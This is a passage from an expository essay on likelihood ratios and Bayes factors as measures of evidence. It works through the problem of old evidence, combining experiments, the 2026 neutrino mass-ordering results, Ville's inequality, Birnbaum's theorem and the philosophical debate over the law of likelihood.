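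Amelino-Camelia notes that the loose cable was not among the faults that the community had suspected. The 2011 result raised the probability of the general hypothesis that something was wrong with the timing. Anyone who had assigned probability only to the specific faults under discussion would have lowered the probability of a fault each time the team ruled one out, and would have ended up much too confident that neutrinos travel faster than light.

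### Evidence that was known before the theory

Bayes' rule describes what happens when we learn a result, but scientists often support a new theory with facts they already know. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the rule then seems to give the wrong answer. Astronomers had known about the unexplained advance in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, yet it was among the best evidence he had. If a fact is certain, its probability is 1 whichever theory we suppose to be true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 and the fact can't raise the probability of any theory.

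One reply is that the likelihood should not depend on what anyone knows. General relativity, together with a description of the measurement error, gives a probability density for each possible advance of Mercury's perihelion, and those densities are the same whether or not astronomers have measured the advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia adopts this view by defining the prior to exclude the evidence whose likelihood we are about to use. Jefferys and Berger take the same approach in calculating their Bayes factor of 28.6 to 1 for Mercury.

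This works well when we can separate the evidence from the rest of our knowledge. It is harder for those who treat every probability as a person's actual degree of belief, because they have to imagine what that person would have believed without knowing the evidence. For example, if Einstein had never heard of Mercury's anomaly, he might have developed a different theory, or none.

Daniel Garber offered another solution. Einstein already knew that Mercury's orbit advances by 43 arcseconds per century. In November 1915 he learned that his theory implies this advance, and that discovery could raise the theory's probability. Suppose that a wrong theory was equally likely to imply any advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds. It would have had one chance in 50 of implying a value within 1 arcsecond of 43, whereas a correct theory would almost certainly have done so, given an accurate measurement. The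 result of Einstein's calculation would then favour his theory by nearly 50 to 1. Richard Jeffrey, who regarded the problem of old evidence as the "really troubling one" of Glymour's objections, developed Garber's solution further.

Garber's solution requires changing the usual theory, which assumes that a rational person already knows all the logical consequences of a hypothesis. It also explains only why Einstein became more confident in 1915. Mercury's orbit is still evidence for a student today, who may learn general relativity and its implication for Mercury together and so have no earlier opinion to revise. The first reply covers this case, so the two replies are better seen as answers to different questions, one about how strongly a fact supports a theory and the other about how a particular person's opinion changed.

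The order of events can still matter in practice, because someone who knows the answer may build a theory to fit it. Arbital argues that this is less of a worry for a theory like Newton's, which gives everyone the same predictions. Even so, Newton might have designed his theory to fit the known orbits, only for it to fail on new ones. Known facts are also easy to count twice. Someone whose prior for general relativity already reflects its success with Mercury should not multiply the odds by 28.6 again.

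## Combining the ratios of several experiments

If two results are independent given each theory, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ratios of 5 to 1 and 4 to 1 combine to give 20 to 1. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a warped coin that may be fair, landing heads half the time, or biased, landing heads three-quarters of the time. Each head multiplies the ratio in favour of bias by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. If 100 tosses give 72 heads, the ratio is 1.5⁷² × 0.5²⁸, or about 18,000 to 1. Someone who initially favoured the coin being fair by 100 to 1 should now favour it being biased by about 178 to 1.

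The words "given each theory" matter because the tosses are not independent for someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is true. At even odds, the first toss has a 62.5% chance of landing heads, and a head raises the chance for the next toss to 65%, but only because it makes the biased coin more probable. Once we assume either hypothesis, the result of one toss doesn't change the chance of heads on the next.

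When results are not independent in this sense, we can still multiply, but we have to calculate the second ratio as if we already knew the first result:

P(x₁, x₂ | A) / P(x₁, x₂ | B) = [P(x₁ | A) / P(x₁ | B)] · [P(x₂ | x₁, A) / P(x₂ | x₁, B)]

The two drops were timed with the same watch, and the errors had a correlation of 0.5. The first reading gave a ratio of 7.4 to 1, and the second multiplied that ratio by only 1.9.

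### Experiments that share an adjustable parameter

An unknown parameter links results in the same way as a shared error. For example, the rival to the fair coin might be a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 100% equally probable. Before the first toss, this hypothesis gives heads a probability of 50%, just as the fair coin does. Each toss taken alone therefore has a ratio of 1 to 1, and multiplying 100 of these ratios gives 1 to 1. But the Bayes factor for 72 heads in 100 tosses is about 2,500 to 1 against the fair coin.

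The multiplication fails because early tosses are evidence about the bias, and so about later tosses. Under the hypothesis of unknown bias, after h heads in n tosses, the next toss has a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. If we use these updated probabilities, the 100 ratios multiply to 2,500.

Multiplying maximised ratios can exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a theory fixes the value of a constant, and one experiment measures it two sigma too high and another two sigma too low. A rival theory that leaves the constant adjustable can fit either result perfectly, which gives a maximised ratio of 7.4 to 1 each time and a product of 55 to 1. But that product requires the constant to have a different value in each experiment. If the constant must have the same value in both, the best-fitting value is the one the first theory predicted, and the ratio is 1 to 1.

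### The ordering of the neutrino masses

The evidence about neutrino masses depends on this requirement that experiments share one value. Neutrinos have three possible masses. The second is slightly larger than the first, and the third differs from both by more, but physicists do not know whether it is larger or smaller than the other two. They call the ordering normal if the third mass is the largest and inverted if it is the smallest. With only three neutrinos, one of these orderings must be true, so we don't have to allow for any other.

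Neutrinos also come in three types, called electron, muon and tau, and each type is a mixture of the three masses. As a neutrino travels, the mixture changes, so a detector may register a different type from the one that was produced. How quickly this happens depends on the differences between the squares of the masses, which physicists call splittings. An experiment at a fixed distance from the source can measure a splitting by finding the energy at which the fewest neutrinos of the original type arrive.

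Reactors produce electron antineutrinos, while accelerators produce mainly muon neutrinos. Both kinds of experiment measure a weighted average of two splittings, between the third and first masses and between the third and second. The splitting between the third and first masses has about 70% of the weight in reactor experiments and about 30% in accelerator experiments. The table uses round figures, in thousandths of a squared electronvolt, and leaves out a small correction to the accelerator average.

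| Splitting | Normal ordering | Inverted ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Between third and first masses | 2.500 | 2.426 |
| Between third and second masses | 2.426 | 2.500 |
| Reactor average | 2.478 | 2.448 |
| Accelerator average | 2.448 | 2.478 |

The second mass is slightly larger than the first, so it is closer to a heavy third mass and further from a light one. The reactor average is therefore the larger of the two averages under the normal ordering and the smaller under the inverted ordering, by about 1% in each case. Machado and Pinheiro (2026), in *Where does the neutrino Mass Ordering preference come from?*, put the total change between the orderings at 1.6% to 3.2%, depending on the correction.

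Each team assumes an ordering and converts its average into one of the two splittings. If the assumption is right, reactor and accelerator experiments should agree, and if it is wrong, their results should differ by a few percent. *Determining Neutrino Mass Ordering with NOvA and Upcoming JUNO Measurements* (Abubakar, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compares NOvA, an American experiment that detects accelerator neutrinos 810 kilometres from their source, with Daya Bay, a reactor experiment in China. Under the normal ordering, the values are 2.431 for NOvA and 2.466 for Daya Bay, and under the inverted ordering they are 2.479 and 2.571. The uncertainties are about 0.036 for NOvA and 0.060 for Daya Bay, so the two results are 0.5 sigma apart under the normal ordering and 1.3 sigma apart under the inverted one.

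The bell-curve formula turns this into a ratio of about 2 to 1 in favour of the normal ordering. NOvA's data had given the normal ordering a probability of 70%. Adding Daya Bay's data raised it to 87%, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. The rest of the increase probably comes from Daya Bay's measurement of how the neutrino types mix, which NOvA also used.

### JUNO's first result on the ordering

The Jiangmen Underground Neutrino Observatory (JUNO) contains 20,000 tonnes of liquid that gives off light when an antineutrino interacts in it. It lies about 52.5 kilometres from eight reactor cores in southern China. At that distance, the differences between the squared neutrino masses leave fine ripples in the antineutrinos' energy spectrum. With enough data, JUNO should be able to determine the ordering of the masses from the ripples alone.

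*Measurement of Neutrino Oscillation Parameters at JUNO* (Adam, Ahola et al., 2026) analyses 8,294 candidate events from 207 days of data. The ripples in the energy spectrum so far fit several values of the mass splitting almost equally well, and the team used Daya Bay's less precise value to choose among them. This gave the splitting to about 1%, but the two mass orderings still fit almost equally well. After the team added the values from accelerator experiments, the chi-squared for the normal ordering was 4.86 lower than for the inverted ordering.

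That difference corresponds to a maximised ratio of exp(2.43), or about 11 to 1. Adam and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 10.18. The two figures are close because both orderings have the same adjustable parameters, with similar ranges, so averaging reduces their likelihoods by about the same factor. For dark energy, where only one of the theories had the extra parameters, averaging reduced the ratio by a factor of about 900.

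With even prior odds, JUNO's Bayes factor of 10.18 gives the normal ordering a probability of 91% and the inverted ordering about 9%. The p-value for the inverted ordering is lower, at 0.0197, which the team reports as 2.1 sigma. NOvA's paper uses another convention, in which a Bayes factor of about 370 counts as three sigma. On that scale, JUNO's 91% is about 1.7 sigma.

Multiplying JUNO's ratio of 10.18 by the odds of 6.7 to 1 from NOvA and Daya Bay would be wrong, because the product, 68 to 1, would count the comparison between those two experiments twice. The JUNO team avoided another kind of double counting by using only the splittings from the accelerator experiments and leaving out the evidence those experiments had already given for one ordering.

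In an earlier analysis of JUNO's first 59 days, *Lessons from the first JUNO results* (Esteban, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of evidence. Comparing JUNO's value for the mass splitting with the value from other experiments favoured the normal ordering by 3.05 in chi-squared, or 4.6 to 1. The other experiments alone favoured it by 1.49, or 2.1 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 9.7 to 1, close to the 10.1 to 1 from a fit to all the data together. Multiplication works well here because each piece of evidence enters only once.

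The same team also tested how much the result depended on JUNO's energy scale. Shifting the scale by 2.4% reduced the ratio from 4.6 to 1.2, but that shift is about five times the stated uncertainty and would spoil the agreement with JUNO's published energy spectrum. The accelerator measurements are much less secure.

### NOvA and T2K point in opposite directions

Machado and Pinheiro repeated JUNO's analysis with one accelerator experiment at a time. Data from T2K, which sends muon neutrinos 295 kilometres across Japan, agree with the reactor data if the ordering is inverted. Adding them to the reactor data multiplies the ratio by about 3 in favour of the inverted ordering. Adding NOvA's data instead multiplies it by about 6 in favour of the normal ordering, under which NOvA and the reactor data agree.

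The table shows how the ratio changes as more data are added. The last row also includes data from MINOS, an older accelerator experiment, and from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice.

| Data | Difference in chi-squared | Ratio for the normal ordering |
|---|---|---|
| JUNO alone | 1.84 | 2.5 to 1 |
| JUNO and Daya Bay | 0.21 | 1.1 to 1 |
| The same, with NOvA and T2K | 1.74 | 2.4 to 1 |
| The same, with T2K moved to NOvA's value | 5.19 | 13 to 1 |
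| JUNO and Daya Bay, with all four muon-neutrino experiments | 5.91 | 19 to 1 |

Making the two reactor experiments in the first two rows share one value of the splitting removes nearly all of JUNO's 2.5 to 1 preference for the normal ordering. JUNO's best fits are at 1.96 for the normal ordering and 2.15 for the inverted, far below Daya Bay's value of about 2.5, so sharing a value raises chi-squared by 5.6 under the normal ordering and 4.0 under the inverted one. Multiplying the two experiments' ratios would leave JUNO's ratio unchanged, because Daya Bay's splitting alone favours neither ordering.

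The splittings measured by T2K and NOvA differ by 3.5%, slightly more than the change that separates the two orderings. If both experiments had found NOvA's value, the evidence for the normal ordering would be much stronger, as the fourth row shows. If both had found T2K's, the data would disfavour the normal ordering by 1.7 sigma. Machado and Pinheiro stress that this is only an exercise, because adding the two chi-squared curves ignores other parameters that the experiments share.

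A difference of 3.5% is only about one sigma, so chance could easily have produced it. A modelling error could also explain it. In both experiments, physicists work out each neutrino's energy from the particles it produces when it hits an atomic nucleus, but they do not fully understand those collisions. Machado and Pinheiro conclude that physicists would need to understand the collisions to about 1% for this comparison to settle the ordering. JUNO's ratio of 10 to 1 is therefore a fair summary of the data as published, but it depends on accelerator results that have not yet converged on a common value.

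### Atmospheric neutrinos

Atmospheric neutrinos test the ordering in a different way. Cosmic rays produce them all around the Earth, and those that reach a detector from below have crossed the planet. Electrons in the Earth make more muon neutrinos turn into electron neutrinos if the ordering is normal, and have the same effect on antineutrinos if it is inverted. The effect is larger than a shift of a few percent in a splitting, but detectors can only partly separate neutrinos from antineutrinos.

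*Evidence for Normal Neutrino Ordering with Combined Atmospheric Neutrino Experiments* (Jin, Argüelles and colleagues, 2026) jointly fits data from three detectors: Super-Kamiokande in Japan, IceCube, and ORCA in the Mediterranean. Fitted separately, their data favour the normal ordering by 6.2, 1.6 and 0.5 in chi-squared. These figures add up to 8.3, a likelihood ratio of 63 to 1, but the joint fit gives 11.0, or about 245 to 1.

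The joint ratio is larger than the product because the detectors share other uncertain quantities besides the splitting. Their neutrinos are produced in the same atmosphere and interact with water or ice in the same ways, and neither the production nor the interactions are known exactly. A fit to one detector's data can adjust these quantities to suit the inverted ordering, but the joint fit must use the same adjustments for all three detectors.

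Jin and colleagues simulated the experiments to find out how often chance would produce such a result. When they assumed the inverted ordering, only 2 of 4,397 simulations favoured the normal ordering as strongly as the real data did, which corresponds to 3.3 sigma. About 8.5% did when they assumed the normal ordering, so the real data favour it somewhat more strongly than expected even if it is correct. Adding JUNO's data raised the difference in chi-squared to 15.1, a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 to 1. With even prior odds, the normal ordering would have a probability of 99.95%.

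There are good reasons not to accept that figure yet. Even under the normal ordering, the model fits the atmospheric data poorly, with a p-value of 0.011. Jin and colleagues trace the poor fit mainly to ORCA and think the small number of simulated events in its public data is largely responsible. The three detectors' results also differ more than they should, with a p-value of 0.014. If the model of the detectors or the atmosphere is wrong, the ratio compares two false hypotheses, because both include that model.

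Machado and Pinheiro also cite a cosmological upper limit of 64 thousandths of an electronvolt on the sum of the three neutrino masses. The inverted ordering requires a sum of at least about 100 thousandths, and the normal ordering at least about 60. However, the limit assumes constant dark energy, so a result that combines it with the neutrino data is also subject to the dispute about DESI.

### What happens as evidence accumulates

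If we could keep adding independent results, we would expect the true theory to win in the end. How quickly it wins depends on the average weight of evidence per observation. If theory A is true, and we use natural logarithms, that average is

D(A‖B) = Σ P(x | A) · ln[ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

where the sum runs over all possible results. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of B from A. For two bell curves of equal width it is d²/2, the expected logarithm we used to judge whether an experiment was worth doing.

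The divergence is never negative. If A is true, the ratio of B's probability to A's averages 1. The logarithm of a number y is never more than y − 1, so the logarithm of this ratio averages at most 0. The divergence is the average logarithm of the inverse ratio, so it is at least 0. It equals 0 only when A and B give every result the same probability.

If the warped coin lands heads three-quarters of the time, each toss adds an average of 0.131 to the logarithm of the ratio. If the coin is fair, each toss subtracts an average of 0.144. The evidence therefore builds up slightly faster when the coin is fair. The table assumes the coin is biased.

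| Tosses | Typical ratio for the biased coin | Chance that the data favour the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 to 1 | 22% |
| 50 | 690 to 1 | 3% |
| 100 | 480,000 to 1 | 0.5% |

In Hawthorne's example, 72 heads gave a likelihood ratio of only 18,000 to 1, because the biased coin lands heads 75 times in 100 on average and each head short of 75 divides the ratio by 3.

Hawthorne's Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem covers sequences of different experiments. If theory A is true and theory B gives different probabilities to some of the possible results, a long enough series of such experiments will very probably bring the likelihood ratio of B to A close to zero. The theorem also sets a minimum for this probability after a given amount of evidence. It holds for any prior odds because it concerns only the likelihood ratio.

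The theorem does not guarantee that more of the same data will be enough. If both theories make the same predictions for an experiment, repeating it leaves the ratio unchanged. An error that affects every reading also limits how much repetition can help. Machado and Pinheiro estimate that, if the ordering is normal, another 1,500 days of JUNO data would raise the evidence against the inverted ordering from 1.9 to 2.8 sigma in their comparison. A perfect reactor measurement would raise it only to 2.9 sigma, because the accelerator values would still be uncertain. To strengthen the evidence from this comparison further, physicists need better accelerator measurements. They could still determine the ordering in other ways, using JUNO's ripples and atmospheric neutrinos.

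### When both theories are false

Suppose the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, so that both hypotheses are wrong. If T stands for the true probabilities, the average logarithm of the ratio per observation is

D(T‖B) − D(T‖A)

The ratio will therefore tend to favour whichever theory has the smaller divergence from the truth. For this coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the fair hypothesis and 0.054 for the biased one. Over 1,000 tosses, that difference of 0.034 typically produces a ratio of about 600 trillion to 1 in favour of a fair coin, even though the coin is not fair and a simple count of heads would make that obvious.

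A theory that is closer in this sense gives better probabilities for the results being collected, but it may be wrong about everything else. OPERA's first result favoured faster-than-light neutrinos over relativity with accurate timing by 16 million to 1, and both hypotheses were false. Collecting more neutrinos with the same loose cable would have increased the ratio further.

### How often the evidence can mislead

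If a simple theory A is true, the chance that the evidence will ever favour a fixed rival B by k to 1 or more is at most 1 in k. This is the same limit as for a single experiment, and it holds even if someone checks the ratio after every observation and stops whenever they like.

The proof needs only the rule that probabilities add up to no more than one. List every sequence of results in which the ratio reaches k for the first time at the last result. For each sequence s on the list, the ratio is at least k, so

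P(s | A) ≤ P(s | B) / k

We can now add up both sides over the whole list. No two of these sequences can happen together, because the ratio reaches k for the first time only once. The probabilities P(s | B) therefore add up to at most 1, and the probabilities P(s | A) add up to at most 1/k. The second total is the chance, if A is true, that the ratio ever reaches k. For continuous measurements, integrals replace the sums.

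Chugg and colleagues call this Ville's inequality, after a result from 1939. It means that an experimenter who keeps tossing a fair coin until the data favour the biased one by 20 to 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever succeeding, even with no limit on the number of tosses. For this coin, the chance is between 1 in 30 and 1 in 20, because a head multiplies the ratio by 1.5, so the ratio is still below 30 when it first reaches 20. An experimenter who instead kept tossing until the p-value fell below 0.05 would be certain to succeed eventually.

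The limit also applies to the product of the ratios from a series of studies by different groups, even if each group looks at the earlier results before deciding whether to run another study. It is guaranteed only if theory A's probabilities are right, which requires a correct description of the instruments.

### Refitting the rival

The limit fails if someone adjusts the rival to fit the data each time they calculate the ratio. Suppose the rival to a fair coin is a coin whose bias equals the proportion of heads so far. Whether the first toss lands heads or tails, the refitted rival gives that result a probability of 100%, and the fair coin gives it 50%, so the ratio is always 2 to 1 against the fair coin. If the coin is fair, a fixed rival reaches that ratio on the first toss at most half the time.

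The proof fails because the refitted rival's probabilities add up to more than one. For a single toss, it assigns 100% to heads and 100% to tails, as Thag did with his falling rock. For 100 tosses, the total is about 13. Each possible sequence gets the bias that fits it best, and no single hypothesis could assign all those probabilities. If the tosses continue, the proportion of heads will eventually be enough sigmas from 50% for the refitted ratio to reach any value we choose, so an experimenter who keeps tossing is sure to find evidence of 1,000 to 1 against a fair coin.

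Chugg and colleagues describe how to fix this problem by fitting the rival only to earlier data. We can use the previous tosses in any way to choose the rival's bias for the next toss, as long as we choose it before seeing the result. The probabilities for the next toss then add up to one, so the limit holds again. One such choice is (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in the n tosses so far. For 72 heads in 100 tosses, this gives 2,500 to 1 against the fair coin, while refitting the rival to all 100 tosses gives 22,000 to 1.

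If theory A has adjustable parameters too, we can fit them to all the data without breaking the limit. The best fit makes the data at least as probable as the true values do, so fitting cannot increase the ratio against A.

The maximised ratios for the neutrino mass ordering come from refitting both orderings to all the data. The 1-in-k limit therefore does not automatically apply to them, so the teams rely on simulations. For JUNO's ratio of 11 to 1, the limit for a fixed rival would be about 9%, and the simulated chance is 2%. For the atmospheric ratio of 245 to 1, the limit would be 0.4%, and the simulated chance is about 0.05%. Both simulated chances are well below these limits, probably because the two orderings have the same parameters to adjust and neither gains much more than the other from refitting.

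## Does the likelihood ratio measure the strength of evidence?

When we multiply the likelihood ratios from several experiments, we treat each ratio as an amount of evidence. This relies on what philosophers call the law of likelihood, which has two parts. The first is that a result favours theory A over theory B if it is more probable under A than under B. The second is that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours A. The second is harder to defend, and someone can accept the first without it.

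The idea predates its name. Hacking (1972), reviewing Edwards's book *Likelihood*, recounts an example that the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1777. Arrows cluster around a bull's-eye, and either a master or a novice shot them. We favour the master, because a novice would have been far less likely to produce such a cluster. Leonhard Euler replied that this advice was metaphysics, not mathematics.

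In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking built a theory of statistical support on the idea, in which we should reject a hypothesis only if some rival is much better supported. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards defended the idea in a 1972 book and measured support by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In 1997 the statistician Richard Royall stated both parts of the law in one sentence, which most writers now quote. Zhang and Zhang note in *Likelihood and Consilience* that Royall seemed to credit Hacking with this wording, though Hacking had not stated the law in quite those terms.

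### The argument from Bayes' rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives the law from Bayes' rule. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence for theory A over theory B is whatever should change the odds on A against B.
2. A result changes those odds only by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio.
3. The likelihood ratio therefore measures the strength of the evidence.

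The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, not on their size. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is extremely improbable whether the coin is fair or biased, but it may still be weak evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

The second premise is a theorem, so a critic has to question the first premise or the step to the conclusion. We could, for example, measure a change in opinion by subtraction instead of division. A likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 raises a probability of 1% to 9%, and a probability of 50% to 91%. By subtraction, the first person's opinion changes by 8 percentage points and the second's by 41. The ratio is the same for both, which is an advantage if we want the strength of evidence to depend only on the data and the theories.

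Many of the law's supporters can't use this argument, because they don't think scientific theories have objective prior probabilities. They have to treat the law as an axiom or find another argument for it.

### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published an argument for the likelihood principle without using prior probabilities. Under this principle, which is weaker than the law of likelihood, two results are equally good evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional for every value of that parameter.

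Suppose that two experimenters each toss a warped coin 12 times and get 9 heads and 3 tails. One had planned to make 12 tosses. The other had planned to stop at the third tail, which happened to come on the twelfth toss. If the coin lands heads with probability p, the probabilities of their results are

planned 12 tosses: 220 p⁹(1 − p)³

planned to stop at the third tail: 55 p⁹(1 − p)³

One expression is always four times the other, so the factor of four cancels in any likelihood ratio. Both results favour a coin that lands heads 75% of the time over a fair coin by 4.8 to 1. But the p-value for a fair coin, counting only deviations towards heads, is 0.033 for the experimenter who planned to stop at the third tail and 0.073 for the other. An editor who required a p-value below 0.05 would publish only the first of these results.

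The likelihood principle implies that the two experimenters have the same evidence about the coin. Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two others that many users of p-values accept, the conditionality principle and the sufficiency principle. Under the conditionality principle, if a random choice unrelated to the coin's bias decides which experiment to run, the evidence is the same as if nobody had considered the other experiment. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of one experiment are equally good evidence if they agree in everything that bears on the bias.

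The proof imagines that the flip of another coin, a fair one, had decided which plan to follow:

1. By conditionality, 9 heads in 12 planned tosses is the same evidence whether or not a flip chose that plan.
2. By conditionality again, a third tail on the twelfth toss is the same evidence whether or not a flip chose the plan to stop there.
3. Suppose we hear only that one of these two results occurred. The probability that it came from the 12-toss plan is 80%, whatever the coin's bias. Finding out which plan it was would therefore tell us nothing about the bias, so by sufficiency the two results are equal as evidence within the combined experiment.
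4. The original results are therefore equal as evidence too.

Critics have mostly attacked the premises. In *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, Durbin (1970) proposed that we should condition only on features determined by the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameter. Here that summary need only record the numbers of heads and tails. Those numbers don't reveal which plan the flip chose, so Durbin's restriction would rule out steps 1 and 2.

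The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014) that the proof applies two incompatible instructions to the same data. On her reading, the sufficiency principle applies to calculations for the combined experiment, where the p-value is the average of 0.073 and 0.033, or 0.053. The conditionality principle rules out that calculation once we know which experiment took place. She concludes that a statistician can follow both principles and still report 0.073 for one experimenter and 0.033 for the other.

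Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, agree that the proof fails if sufficiency has Mayo's meaning. But Birnbaum's version concerns the conclusion someone finally draws, whatever calculation led to it, so anyone who draws different conclusions from the two results violates it. The theorem therefore seems sound as Birnbaum stated it, and the dispute is about whether users of p-values have reason to accept his version of sufficiency.

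Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects to the proof's chain of steps, because relations don't always carry over from one link to the next. For example, 2 and 6 have a common factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Peña and Berger answer that "the same evidence" is an equality, and equalities do carry over. That seems right, but it makes the conditionality principle a stronger claim than it first appears. Evans gives an example in which we can condition in two ways. Both leave a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, but the estimate's error rates depend on which we choose, and Evans doubts that many frequentists would call the evidence the same.

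Gandenberger's proof in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* avoids two of the standard responses to Birnbaum's, but he warns against treating such proofs as arguments against frequentist methods. In Gandenberger and Hennig (2013), *Blogging Birnbaum's Proof*, he suggests that a frequentist could accept that the two results are equal as evidence and still care more about controlling long-run errors. Birnbaum had himself rejected the likelihood principle by 1969. Mayo quotes his complaint that likelihood allows no useful appraisal or control of "probabilities of erroneous interpretations".

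Even if we accept every step, the law of likelihood does not follow from the theorem. The theorem establishes when two results are equally strong evidence, but not how strong they are. A measure equal to the square root of the likelihood ratio would also satisfy the likelihood principle. To justify the claim about strength, we need either the argument from Bayes' rule or a separate axiom.

### Two puzzles with cards

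We shuffle an ordinary-looking deck, turn over the top card and find the ace of diamonds. A normal deck gives that card a probability of 1 in 52, and a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds gives it a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 52 to 1 in favour of the trick deck. Whatever card we had drawn, the ratio would have favoured the matching trick deck by the same amount. Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* quotes Royall's admission that this seems unfair, because we'll always find strong evidence that a normal deck isn't normal.

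Royall answered that strong evidence need not produce belief. We may still think the deck is normal because trick decks are rare, and a factor of 52 is not enough to outweigh their rarity.

Suppose that one deck in 1,000 is a trick deck made up of a single repeated card, and that all 52 kinds of trick deck are equally common. The deck of aces of diamonds starts with a probability of 1 in 52,000, and drawing the ace of diamonds raises it to 1 in 1,000. The draw also rules out the other 51 kinds, so the probability that the deck is *some* kind of trick deck is still 1 in 1,000. Under that broader hypothesis, the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds was 1 in 52, the same as for a normal deck, so the Bayes factor is 1. The ratio of 52 to 1 is correct for comparing the deck of aces of diamonds with a normal deck, but it is not evidence of trickery in general. If we replace the card, shuffle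 and draw the ace of diamonds again, the probability of a trick deck rises to about 5%.

The philosopher Branden Fitelson raised a different problem. Someone draws a card from a standard deck and tells us only that it is a spade. That report has a probability of 1 if the card is the ace of spades, and 1/2 if the card is black. The law seems to imply that the report favours "ace of spades" over "black" by 2 to 1, even though the report proves the card is black and leaves only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace.

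The usual reply is that the law of likelihood covers only incompatible hypotheses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it with that restriction. The ace of spades is a black card, so the two hypotheses in the example are not rivals. The restriction has a good justification apart from avoiding this example. If a result proves theory B, it is impossible under any theory A that is incompatible with B. Its likelihood under A is therefore zero, so the ratio can't favour A.

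The comparison becomes fair if we replace "black" with "black, but not the ace of spades". Of those 25 cards, 12 are spades, so the report favours the ace of spades by 25 to 12. The odds on the ace rise from 1:25 to 1:12. The ratio correctly describes this change, and the ace remains improbable.

### Likelihoodists, Bayesians and error statisticians

Likelihoodists such as Edwards and Royall think scientists should report likelihood ratios and leave prior probabilities to their readers. Royall distinguished what the data are evidence for from what to believe and what to do. On his account, a positive medical test is evidence of the disorder even if the patient is probably healthy.

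Strict likelihoodists can't assign a single likelihood ratio to a composite hypothesis such as "the coin is biased towards heads", because they consider any weighting of the possible biases too subjective. Yet many experimenters would want to test such a claim.

The likelihoodist approach also gives no guidance about what to believe. *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (Gandenberger 2014) sets out minimal requirements for a rule about which hypotheses to commit to, and proves that no rule based only on likelihoods can meet them. In the deck example, if we accepted any theory that the data favour by 50 to 1, we would conclude after the first draw from every deck that it was a trick deck. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* argues in reply that likelihood ratios can still guide beliefs about which of two theories is more credible, even without well-grounded priors.

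Bayesians accept that likelihood ratios can guide belief only when combined with priors, and they supply the priors. They derive the law of likelihood from Bayes' rule instead of assuming it as an axiom. They can also compare composite hypotheses, but the strength of the evidence then depends on the prior for the adjustable parameters, as it did for dark energy.

Error statisticians reject the law of likelihood. Mayo, the best-known defender of this view among philosophers, argues that data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. To judge this, we need to know how often the whole procedure would produce such a result by mistake. If we draw the ace of diamonds, the likelihood ratio favours a deck made up entirely of aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1, whether we named that trick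 deck before or after seeing the card. But with a normal deck, we would wrongly favour the trick deck in only one draw in 52 if we named it in advance, and in every draw if we chose it to match the card.

George Barnard, a British statistician, described the extreme case in his 1972 review of Hacking's 1965 book: whatever happens, there is always the rival hypothesis that it had to happen. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the likelihood ratio favours this hypothesis over fairness by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, to 1. Mayo reports in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* that Barnard later abandoned the likelihood principle, or at least greatly restricted it. She attributes the change to cases in which an experimenter keeps sampling until the data look good and the rival hypothesis does not specify a single value.

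A Bayesian can treat Barnard's rival like the trick deck. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of tosses and one such rival for each. If all these rivals are equally probable beforehand, their average likelihood equals that of a fair coin, and the enormous ratio disappears.

Mayo objects that a hypothesis constructed to fit the data won't always have a low prior, because it may be plausible. Suppose researchers test a useless drug and examine 20 separate subgroups of patients. The chance that the estimated effect in at least one subgroup differs from zero by two sigma or more is about 60%. If that subgroup is women over 60, the hypothesis that the drug helps them may be quite plausible, and its prior does not depend on whether anyone wrote it down before the trial.

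A Bayesian would answer that the data include all 20 subgroups. If the rival is "the drug works in one of these subgroups", its likelihood is an average over the subgroups, and the unremarkable ones lower it. This is a good answer if the researchers report every subgroup. Readers who see only the best one can't make the correction, and an ordinary p-value would mislead them too. So Mayo is right that we need to know how researchers chose the rival, and readers can't learn this from a published ratio. The ratio can still measure evidence between two hypotheses fixed in advance.

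### Does a ratio always mean the same?

Hacking himself had doubts about the law. In his review of Edwards, he was willing to grant for the sake of argument that the theory with the higher likelihood is better supported, but he knew of "no compelling argument" that a given ratio represents the same amount of support in two unrelated problems.

Hacking's example is an army that captures an enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2176. If the numbers start at 1 and there are N tanks, this number has a probability of 1/N, as long as N is at least 2,176. The best-supported total is therefore 2,176, and the data favour it over 3,000 by 3,000/2,176, or 1.38 to 1. We get the same ratio when a measurement with normally distributed error matches one prediction exactly and is 0.8 standard deviations from another. Hacking saw no reason to say the support was equal in these two cases.

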